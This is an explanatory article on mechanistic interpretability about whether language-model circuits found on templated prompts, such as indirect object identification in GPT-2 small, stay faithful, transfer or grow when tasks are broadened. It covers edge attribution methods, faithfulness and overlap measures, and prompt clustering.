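# How Language Model Circuits Grow or Lose Faithfulness When Tasks Are Broadened Beyond Templated Prompts

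## Circuits, templated prompts and how growth is measured

A circuit is a small part of an artificial neural network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers start with a model's tens of thousands of internal connections, or a million, and narrow them down to the ones that matter for the task. Working out what each connection does is a later step.

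Most published circuits come from templated prompts. A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots for names, numbers or other words. The best-known one is for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Changing the names and objects produces as many prompts as researchers want. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Templates are practical because ordinary text rarely comes in the matched pairs that the usual methods need. These methods compare a prompt with an altered copy, position by position, so both must have the same number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model takes as input). It also helps if the answer is a single token.

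A circuit found with one template may be the model's way of doing the task, or only its way of handling that sentence pattern. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) note in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is no prior reason to expect a circuit to work outside the prompts used to find it. Testing whether it does requires broadening the prompts and checking whether the old circuit still suffices.

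### The model as a graph

The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far, with no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation.

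Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks each add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For example, a head at the end of the IOI sentence can read information at "Mary" and write it where the model makes its prediction. An MLP block works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. Each MLP block consists of neurons, and *Weight Patching* (2026) treats every neuron as a separate component because it also adds a vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

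The choice of units for measuring a circuit is called granularity. A circuit's size means little unless the units are given. For example, GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still popular for experiments because it is small, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks but 36,864 MLP neurons. Mueller and colleagues convert all units to edges, counting a whole component as all of its outgoing edges and part of a component as the matching fraction of them.

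An edge is a direct path from one component's output to a later component. Each component reads the stream, which is the sum of all earlier outputs. An experimenter can therefore change a single edge by altering one term in the sum that a later component reads and leaving the other terms alone. Under this definition, GPT-2 small is a graph with 32,491 edges, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the components and some of the edges.

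### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) illustrates the procedure with subject-verb agreement. The clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are". The corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", makes a minimal change that flips the answer to "is". A metric, *m*, measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer over the corrupted one, usually as a difference in logits and sometimes in probability.

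Mueller and colleagues remark that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task, so it deserves more attention than it tends to get. If the corrupted IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the resulting circuit is for preferring the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name in the first place. Changing the corruption rule along with the wording therefore changes two variables at once.

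In the basic experiment, called patching, the experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the value on one edge with the value that edge had on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for "are" drops, the edge contributes to that preference. Patching is one form of ablation, the general term for replacing a component's activity with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. An edge's attribution score on a prompt is the size of the effect of patching it, or an estimate of that size.

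Exact patching requires one run of the model per edge, which means 32,491 runs for each prompt even on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with a first-order approximation. It multiplies the change in an edge's value by the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss (the negative of the metric) responds to a small nudge at the edge's receiving end. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. However, the gradient can be close to zero even where an edge is important. If the model already gives "are" a probability close to 1, a small nudge barely changes the loss, although removing the edge's contribution might change it a lot.

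Hanna and colleagues fix this by borrowing integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input words. Their version, EAP-IG, blends the corrupted input *x′* into the clean input *x* in *m* steps, takes the gradient at each step and averages. (This *m* is only a step count, and five steps were enough in their tests.) For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, with value $z_u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one, the score is

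$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

The difference between EAP and EAP-IG was large on subject-verb agreement. EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they were allowed 1,000 edges because EAP, unlike EAP-IG, had missed an indispensable edge from the input to the first MLP block.

EAP-IG has become the usual method. In 2025 it had the best average results on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. It has since been overtaken there by the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which trains a mask over the components and scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But most of the work on prompt variation was done before that result or without reference to it. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva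 and Yao, 2026) uses EAP-IG by default, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses a close variant that weights the gradients differently.

Researchers next average each edge's single-prompt scores over a whole dataset, which for Rai and colleagues means 600 prompts per dataset. They rank the edges by the absolute value of the average, so that edges with a strong harmful effect are also included, and keep the highest-ranked ones. Some researchers select edges greedily, growing the circuit backwards from the output, and prune whatever ends up disconnected. The cut-off is either a set number of edges or the smallest number that reaches a target faithfulness. The procedure always produces one circuit per dataset, and no step checks whether the dataset's prompts belong together.

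### Faithfulness, transfer and overlap

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. For a circuit *C* in a model *G*, the standard formula is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here *m(C)* is the metric with everything outside *C* ablated, *m(G)* is the metric for the intact model, and *m(∅)* is the metric with everything ablated, which under patching means running the model on the corrupted prompt. If the intact model favours the right answer by 3 logits and the fully ablated model favours the wrong answer by 1, then *m(G)* = 3 and *m(∅)* = −1, and a circuit with *m(C)* = 2.2 has faithfulness (2.2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.8.

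The faithfulness score can fall below 0 or above 1. Some model components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves some of them out can favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. With *m(C)* = 3.8, for example, the score is 1.2. This is as much a mismatch with the model as a score of 0.8, and it doesn't mean the circuit is especially good. Wu and colleagues avoid this confusion by reporting the distance from 1, |1 − *f*|, which they call unfaithfulness. A score below 0 means that the circuit alone favours the wrong answer even more than the fully ablated model does. When the intact and fully ablated models score nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. Of the 817 faithfulness values that Rai and colleagues tabulate for circuits on variants of a task, 125 fall outside the range from 0 to 1, with extremes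 of −0.85 and 2.49.

Comparisons between studies also need some care, because Nainani and colleagues divide *m(C)* by *m(G)* without subtracting a baseline, and the type of ablation can change the score.

Transfer means that a circuit from one variant of a task stays faithful on another variant. A variant is a version of the dataset that keeps the task but changes something about the prompts. The natural yardstick is the circuit that the second variant would have produced for itself, so Rai and colleagues compute a shortfall,

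$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit from variant *i* and $D_j$ is the test set of variant *j*. They count the transfer as a failure only if the shortfall is larger than the wobble they get from resampling the test prompts. The median wobble was 5.6 percentage points, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.91 usually means nothing. Note that transfer has a direction. Of the 136 pairs of variants in their study, 86 transferred one way only.

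Jaccard overlap compares the circuits themselves and ignores what they do:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|},$$

the edges that two circuits share, divided by all the edges that either contains. One can compute it over components instead, and the values then run higher. The scale is unintuitive. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges have an overlap of about 0.026. At the other end, Rai and colleagues split the prompts of a single variant in half, found a circuit on each half and got 0.58, not 1. For circuits of equal size, 0.58 means that each has about 73% of its edges in common with the other. So an overlap of 0.5 between two variants is much closer to "the same circuit" than it sounds, given how unstable discovered circuits are anyway.

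Overlap between circuits takes little compute to measure, but it predicts transfer only when it is very high or very low. Hanna and colleagues found a component overlap of 0.58 between their circuit for naming the country of a capital and their circuit for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference. It also treats all edges alike, although losing one edge may destroy a circuit's faithfulness while losing fifty others does no harm.

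### What can change, and what can happen to the circuit

There are four ways to broaden a task, though the borders between them are soft.

- **Wording** covers changes of phrase or grammar, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" against "How much is 20 plus 40?", or an active sentence against a passive one.
- **Format** is the layout and notation around the same request: "10 + 50 =" against a question in words, or different labels on the fields of a form.
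- **Content** is what fills the slots, for instance "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of Mary and John.
- **Difficulty** goes up with a third name in the sentence, a third number in the sum or a longer list to search.

Rai and colleagues sort their variants into syntax, domain and complexity. These categories cover much the same kinds of change, except that theyput the step from digits to words under domain. One kind of change often brings another with it. For example, lengthening a list makes the task harder and also moves the relevant word to a new position.

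A prompt's wording can be changed separately from its format, and rewording need not change the circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that grade text and varies the grading prompt at two levels. The first rewords the instruction but keeps the field labels, and the second also renames the labels, so that "Premise:" becomes "Statement A:". In a test of whether one statement follows from another, the reworded prompt's circuit shared 74.9% of its edges with the original by the Jaccard measure. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65 to 70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than drawing a fresh sample would have.

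When the prompts broaden, the new circuit can relate to the old one in four ways. The table shows each one for an old circuit of 20 components, along with the calculated overlap and the expected pattern of transfer.

| Outcome | New circuit | Jaccard overlap | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reuse | The same 20 components | 1 | Works in both directions |
| Reuse with additions | The same 20 and 6 more | 0.77 | New circuit works on old prompts; old circuit falls short on new ones |
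| Partial substitution | 12 kept, 8 replaced | 0.43 | Some loss in both directions |
| A different circuit | Hardly any shared | Near chance | Fails in both directions |

In real data, sampling noise pulls the overlap in the top row well below 1. One-way transfer fits reuse with additions, but Rai and colleagues point out that it also fits two distinct mechanisms that share some parts. A mechanism here is a way of computing the answer, and a model may have several for one task. The table also misses a separate possibility listed by Nainani and colleagues, that the same components stay in place but behave differently on the new prompts. Detecting this requires looking at what each head attends to, because neither overlap nor a count of edges would show it.

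### Two measures of growth

One way to measure a circuit's growth is to fix a level of faithfulness and count the edges needed to reach it. Hanna and colleagues, for example, take the smallest circuit they can find that reaches 85%, and Wu and colleagues choose the size at which average unfaithfulness drops below 0.2. Another way is to fix the circuit's size and measure how far faithfulness falls on the broader prompts. Rai and colleagues fix the size at 5% of edges, or about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small and about 50,000 in Llama-3.1-8B.

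We can plot faithfulness against circuit size, with one curve for the narrow prompts and one for the broad ones. If the broad task needs more parts, its curve lies further to the right. The horizontal gap between the curves is the growth in size at a given faithfulness, and the vertical gap is the loss of faithfulness at a given size.

Most studies report the vertical gap, usually by transfer, testing the old circuit on the new prompts. This takes less work because it needs only one circuit size and one evaluation, but it is less informative about how large a circuit gets. An old circuit that scores 0.6 on new prompts may be missing 30 edges or 3,000, or it may be the wrong circuit. A score that stays high is also ambiguous. If a template needs only 2% of the edges and the budget is 5%, the circuit has room for edges that the template never uses but that the next template may need.

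One remedy is to evaluate circuits at many sizes. Mueller and colleagues use ten, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and take the area under the curve. This works for comparing methods but measures compactness poorly. Arora and colleagues object that the area comes mostly from very large circuits. Even a random ranking of edges gains about 0.25 between the half-size circuit and the full model. They also object that scores far above 1 at some sizes can cancel scores below 1 at others. They propose a second measure that counts correct choices and puts size on a logarithmic scale.

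A small calculation shows what is at stake in the choice of measure. Suppose that three templates each need 20 components, that 12 of these are common to all three, and that the other 8 are different every time. One circuit for all three templates then needs 12 + 3 × 8 = 36 components. By size, the circuit has grown by 80%. At a fixed size of 20, the same fact appears as a loss: once the 12 common parts are in, 8 places remain for 24 candidates, and every template goes short unless one of them takes all the places. Now extend the pattern. Ten such templates need 92 components and a hundred need 812, which is hard to call a compact circuit. If later templates mostly draw on parts that earlier ones have already brought in, the total levels off instead. Three templates cannot tell these futures apart. (The sum also assumes that the circuits combine without getting in each other's way, which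 is not guaranteed.)

Averaging edge scores over several templates can hide edges that matter on only a few of them. Wu and colleagues observe that many studies have averaged this way, in the belief that the task's one circuit would emerge. Suppose a dataset contains ten templates in equal numbers. One edge scores 1.0 on a single template and 0 on the other nine, so its average is 0.1. Another scores 0.2 on all ten, so its average is 0.2. A cut-off of 0.15 removes the first edge, although on its own template it matters five times as much as the second. An edge that helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the other half is also removed, because its scores average to zero before the absolute value is taken.

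Rai and colleagues make the same point more generally, warning that aggregate scores may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. The usual check, average faithfulness, does not reveal the omission either. If the pooled circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 on nine templates and 0.2 on the tenth, its average is 0.875, above the customary threshold of 0.8.

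## Mixing two tasks in one dataset

To examine how averaging affects a circuit, Rai and colleagues pooled equal numbers of prompts from two quite different tasks and ran the usual procedure for finding a circuit as if the pool were a single task. They also split ordinary tasks into variants to see whether a single task can contain a similar hidden mixture.

### One circuit for sums and boxes

The experiments use four tasks: IOI, arithmetic addition, entity binding and sequence completion. In arithmetic addition, the model completes prompts like "10 + 50 =". In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name what one of the boxes contains. In sequence completion, the prompt repeats a list of names and stops partway through a repetition, so the model can find the next name earlier in the prompt. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.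 GPT-2 small is used only for the pairing of IOI with sequence completion, because it gets every sum wrong and is poor at entity binding.

Rai and colleagues first confirmed that each task's circuit does badly on the other tasks, which they take as a sign that the tasks use different mechanisms. The table shows faithfulness scores for arithmetic and entity binding on Llama. Every circuit has 5% of the model's edges.

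| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does as well on sums as the arithmetic circuit, and better on boxes than the entity-binding circuit. The second result is possible because ranking edges by their average score isn't guaranteed to find the best circuit of a given size. Someone who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect that the dataset contained two tasks.

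The mixed circuit's edges suggest that it is mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits rather than a new, general mechanism that serves both tasks. Of these edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Across all the task pairs, models and attribution methods that Rai and colleagues tried, 88% to 99% of a mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits.

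Faithfulness can't reveal this because it only measures whether a circuit is sufficient. When the prompt is a sum, the edges for entity binding can go unused, and the formula doesn't penalize unused edges. A circuit that contains two mechanisms can therefore be faithful on both kinds of prompt.

The averaging step also keeps both mechanisms in the circuit. An equal mixture halves the score of every edge that matters for only one task, so these edges keep their order relative to one another. A few edges also score far above the rest, so a strong arithmetic edge stays in the top 5% even at half its score. An equal mixture of two tasks is therefore about the mildest possible test of averaging.

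All three circuits are the same size, and the mixed circuit keeps only 28 + 15 = 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it still scores 0.92 on sums. Either the lost edges did little for arithmetic, or some of the entity-binding edges make up for them. In both cases, 5% of Llama's edges, which is tens of thousands of them, is more than adding two numbers requires. The experiment shows that both mechanisms fit in a circuit of this size, and that arithmetic alone didn't need all of it. It doesn't show how much larger a circuit must be to do both tasks, because nobody measured the smallest circuit for each task and for the mixture.

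### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

The two single-task circuits share at least 28% of their edges, compared with 5% expected by chance, yet neither works on the other's task. Conversely, circuits that share almost no edges can do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask over GPT-2's edges to find a subgraph for IOI, then trained another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two subgraphs have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%, but each picks the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. Chen and colleagues also found a subgraph for IOI with three edges, and could still find good subgraphs after banning any one of the three.

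These results probably overstate how much circuits vary in ordinary use. An optimiser rewarded for avoiding the first subgraph will find routes that attribution methods would never rank highly. Accuracy is also easier to achieve than faithfulness, because the subgraph only has to score the right name above the wrong one, not match the model's margin. But the results do show that low overlap alone is not evidence that two variants use different mechanisms.

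Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a similar conclusion without forcing the circuits to differ. Their task is pure copying, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens and later has to continue a repetition of it. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five models from Pythia, a family of small open models, for a total of 75 circuits.

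Circuits for rare tokens had more edges than circuits for common ones, but edges found in only one frequency band's circuit also helped on the other bands. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extra edges are mostly by-products of the search. Their algorithm removes edges one at a time, and when the model has several routes to the same result, small differences in the input can determine which route the algorithm keeps. A circuit can therefore gain edges on new prompts without the model computing anything new.

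This pattern was visible only because each circuit was tested with just its selected edges. A common shortcut, keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Transfer is a better test than overlap, and Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that it can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue for which one to use. Under one rule, the model copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorised table. In six of the models, direct ablation had already confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules differed both in their edges and in what they could do. The ablations provide evidence of two mechanisms that doesn't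 come from circuit discovery, which Rai and colleagues lack for their mixtures.

### Thirty-two variants, 136 pairs

Rai and colleagues next applied the transfer test within tasks. They built 32 variants: 17 for entity binding, 7 for IOI, 5 for arithmetic and 3 for sequence completion. They compared two variants only if they belonged to the same task and differed along the same axis (syntax, domain or complexity), which gave 136 pairs across the three models. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges and tested it on 200 held-out prompts.

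All 136 pairs use EAP-IG. The choice of method matters because a circuit's failure on other prompts is uninformative if the circuit also fails on the prompts it was found on. With EAP-IG, every circuit scored above 0.3 on its own variant, with a median of 0.90, while 17 of the 59 circuits found with plain EAP scored below 0.3 on theirs.

Rai and colleagues count a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds a noise floor. They estimate the noise for each of the two variants by bootstrapping (redrawing the test prompts at random with replacement) and use the larger estimate as the floor. This accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the 600 prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two halves of the same data differ noticeably, so the true noise must be larger than the floor, and some of the smaller failures may not be real.

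| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 | 101 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs because it has the most variants. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 not at all. These results still support the conclusion that circuits often fail on other variants of their task, but "86 of 136" shouldn't be read as a rate for language tasks in general.

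Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in the "neither" column as their strongest evidence of several mechanisms within one task. Three of them compare IOI with names to IOI with letter labels, one in each of the three models. Another is a different IOI pair, and the remaining three involve the last position in a list of eight boxes. The median overlap between circuits was 0.45 for these seven pairs, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap could not have distinguished the last two groups.

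### What one-way transfer can mean

One-way transfer can occur when a larger mechanism includes a smaller one or when two distinct mechanisms share parts. In the mixing experiment, the mixed circuit is known to hold two mechanisms side by side. It works on sums, while the arithmetic circuit fails on the half of the mixture about boxes. From the scores alone, this one-way transfer looks the same as a larger mechanism absorbing a smaller one. A variant with diverse prompts could produce the same pattern because its circuit also holds separate mechanisms.

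Some one-way results may only reflect a weak circuit for the new variant, since transfer is measured relative to that circuit. On GPT-2, for example, the circuit for IOI sentences that name the giver before the recipient scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the passive circuit scored only 0.52. *GKnow* (2026), a study of factual and stereotyped gender in language models, contains a similar case, in which a circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes was more faithful on a pronoun-based task than the circuit found for that task. When one circuit beats another on the other's own task, the more likely explanation is that the search found a poor circuit for that task.

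The test also counts only shortfalls, so a circuit can overshoot by any amount and still pass. On Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, compared with 1.11 for the native circuit. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit favours the right answer about twice as strongly as the full model. In the other direction, the two-box circuit scored 0.68 on lists of eight, compared with 1.06 for the native circuit, and failed. If the test measured distance from 1, this pair would fail in both directions. The pair is one of the 86, and a two-sided test would probably move others like it into the last column.

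### Whether larger circuits close the gap

Any circuit that fails to transfer to another variant will succeed if it is made large enough, because a circuit with all the edges is the full model. To show how faithfulness changes with size, Rai and colleagues plot it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, for circuits tested on their own variant and on others. They report that the IOI curves separate mainly at small sizes, where some variants fall well below the circuit's own variant while others stay close to it or even exceed it. So at least part of the failure at 5% comes from keeping so few edges.

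The counts of 43, 86 and 7 apply only to circuits with 5% of the edges, however, and the paper gives no matching counts for larger circuits. The size at which a failed transfer starts to succeed would help explain why it failed. If a transfer fails with 5% of the edges and succeeds with 10%, the missing edges were already near the top of the old ranking, and the new variant needs only a modest extension of the circuit. If it takes half the edges in the model, the old ranking was of little use for finding the edges the new variant needs. Rai and colleagues have released the scores at all ten sizes with their code, so anyone could count how many transfers recover at each size.

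### Grouping the prompts before averaging

If averaging merges the mechanisms, one remedy is to sort the prompts first. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery, and their version is DCD-Cluster.

1. Run EAP-IG on each prompt separately. This gives one attribution score per edge, so each prompt becomes a vector with 32,491 entries on GPT-2 or more than a million on Llama.
2. Binarise the vector. Take the edges with the largest absolute scores until they account for 99% of the prompt's total, mark them 1 and mark the rest 0. Two prompts that use the same edges at different strengths now look alike.
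3. Compress each vector to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the prompts differ most. Distances between points are unreliable in a space with a million dimensions.
4. Sort the prompts into *K* groups with *k*-means, an algorithm that places *K* centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one and moves the centres until the groups settle. To choose *K*, a rule called the gap statistic compares how tight the groups are with how tight they would be in random data.
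5. Find a circuit for each group in the ordinary way, by averaging the scores within the group.

The method never uses task labels. On mixtures of about 1,000 prompts from several tasks, it made seven groups on GPT-2, seven on Qwen and eleven on Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2, it also put IOI prompts with two names, three names and letter labels into three separate groups.

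Testing the resulting circuits is harder, because a new prompt doesn't come with a group. Rai and colleagues tried every circuit on every test prompt, kept the highest score and averaged these. An earlier version of their paper reported 86% by this measure for GPT-2 at 5% of the edges, compared with 64% for a single EAP-IG circuit. But taking the best of several attempts raises the score even if the groups are meaningless. Suppose that a prompt's faithfulness under seven circuits varies independently around 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of the seven would then average about 0.91. (Real circuits resemble one another, so the actual boost would be smaller.)

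The control for this splits the prompts at random into the same number of groups and finds a circuit for each. Random splits did almost as well as DCD-Cluster. The earlier version also measured the average shortfall from full faithfulness over all circuit sizes. On GPT-2, the shortfall was 0.130 for the single circuit, 0.041 for random splits and 0.039 for DCD-Cluster. On Llama, random splits and DCD-Cluster tied at 0.007, and on Qwen's entity-binding prompts random splits did slightly better, at 0.018 against 0.020. The earlier version presented the best-of-*K* scores as evidence that the method finds more faithful circuits. The revised version uses these scores only to check that the circuits together cover the test prompts.

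The circuits from random splits do not specialise by task. Each scores about equally on all the tasks, whereas each circuit from DCD-Cluster scores high on the prompts of one task and near zero on the others. This is expected from the mixing experiment, since every random group is itself a small mixture and produces a mixed circuit.

The groups don't match the transfer results well, though. Circuits transfer in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, yet on Llama the method formed a group of 200 prompts, 199 of which had the shortest pattern. It also separated sums with two numbers from sums with three, even though their circuits are interchangeable at 5% of the edges. But in Llama's cross-task mixture it merged entity-binding questions about the first box with those about the eighth, one of the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers. Attribution vectors evidently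 reflect differences between prompts that have little to do with which circuit is sufficient, and can fail to reflect differences that do matter. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

The method also has trouble choosing the number of groups. When it had to form eight groups from entity-binding prompts alone, it separated the first box from the eighth. But when the gap statistic sets the number of groups within a single task, it produces too many, with a median of ten where there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set *K*, the number of groups, to the true number of variants in their within-task tests. A researcher with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know this number, and it is close to what they would want to find out.

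## Indirect object identification with more repeated names

Grouping prompts by their attribution scores does not show what the model does differently in each group. To find out, researchers need to know what each part of a circuit does, and they know this best for IOI in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this circuit by hand, one attention head at a time, so later researchers could repeat a name in the prompt and follow the effect through heads with known roles.

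### A circuit of 26 heads

In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built their dataset from 15 templates, each with the two names in either order. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model carries out a three-step algorithm:

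1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that act on the logits, then the heads that act on those, and so on. At each stage they patched the direct paths from one head to a chosen later component, using a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, none repeated. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

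| Type of head | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
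| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over much of the work if the name movers are ablated |

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the position signal alone turned a margin of 3.55 into −0.99, while reversing the name signal alone left a margin of 1.77. Across all their combinations, the margin was roughly

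$$2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}},$$

where *s* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one. So the model mainly suppresses a place in the sentence, and the identity of the name matters less.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's margin. However, a smaller version with only 13 heads came even closer, missing the margin by 0.1 logits instead of 0.46. The case for the other 13 heads rests on a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit to keep matching the model when the same heads are removed from both. For a removed set *K*, the mismatch is

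$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|,$$

where *F* is the average margin, *C* the circuit and *M* the model. The full circuit did well when *K* was a random set or a whole type of head. But a greedy search found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09 logits, almost the entire original margin. Even on its own templates, then, the circuit was missing parts that the model could use. The count of 26 also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed active throughout. Ablating all of them after the first layer made the model favour the wrong name.

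### Repeating the other name

The algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, because step 2 would discard both and leave nothing to output. This happens if the sentence "Mary had a good day" comes before John gives the drink. Wang and colleagues tried such prompts on the full model. Its margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the margin was 3.64, so the added length did not cause the drop. They left the circuit's behaviour on these prompts to future work.

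Nainani and colleagues studied this in 2024 with two variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, which mention the indirect object two and three times. They ran the full model and the original circuit on both variants. They define faithfulness as the circuit's margin divided by the model's, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Prompts | Model's margin | Old circuit's faithfulness | Old circuit's margin |
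|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 0.895 | 3.1 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 1.285 | 2.7 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 2.586 | 3.2 |

The model does worse with each extra mention of Mary, though much better than the algorithm predicts. The circuit's margin in favor of the correct name stays near 3 throughout, and on TripleIO it is more than twice the model's.

Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 Hacking, after S2, the usual label for the subject's second mention. In the intact model, the second "Mary" sets off the same kind of duplicate signal as the second "John". Wang and colleagues had already seen the S-inhibition heads attend to both of these mentions on such prompts. The model then suppresses both names to some degree, which shrinks the margin.

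However, the circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", because the original templates had no second "Mary". The test ablates everything outside the circuit, including the paths that would have carried the signal that Mary is repeated too. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive only the signal about John's repetition, and they steer the name movers towards Mary, as they would on an ordinary IOI prompt.

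The old circuit therefore succeeds on the new prompts largely because of how it is tested. It would appear to generalise excellently if judged by accuracy or by the transfer test of Rai and colleagues, which penalises only shortfalls. Only the overshoot in faithfulness indicates that something is wrong.

### The same heads with more edges

S2 Hacking explains the circuit's large margin but not how the full model still tends to pick Mary, so Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on each kind of prompt. All three searches found the same 26 heads in the same roles. The circuits have 110 edges for the original prompts, 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO, and the added edges are extra inputs to heads already in the circuit. Faithfulness is between 0.77 and 0.78 for all three, so whatever makes the model favor Mary works mostly through the original heads.

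This is the clearest measured case of a circuit growing by addition. Faithfulness is almost constant, so the edge counts can be compared directly. The circuit has 9% more edges for DoubleIO and 18% more for TripleIO, but the number of heads stays the same. If each circuit contains the smaller ones, the original circuit's Jaccard overlap is 110/120 = 0.92 with the DoubleIO circuit and 110/130 = 0.85 with the TripleIO circuit.

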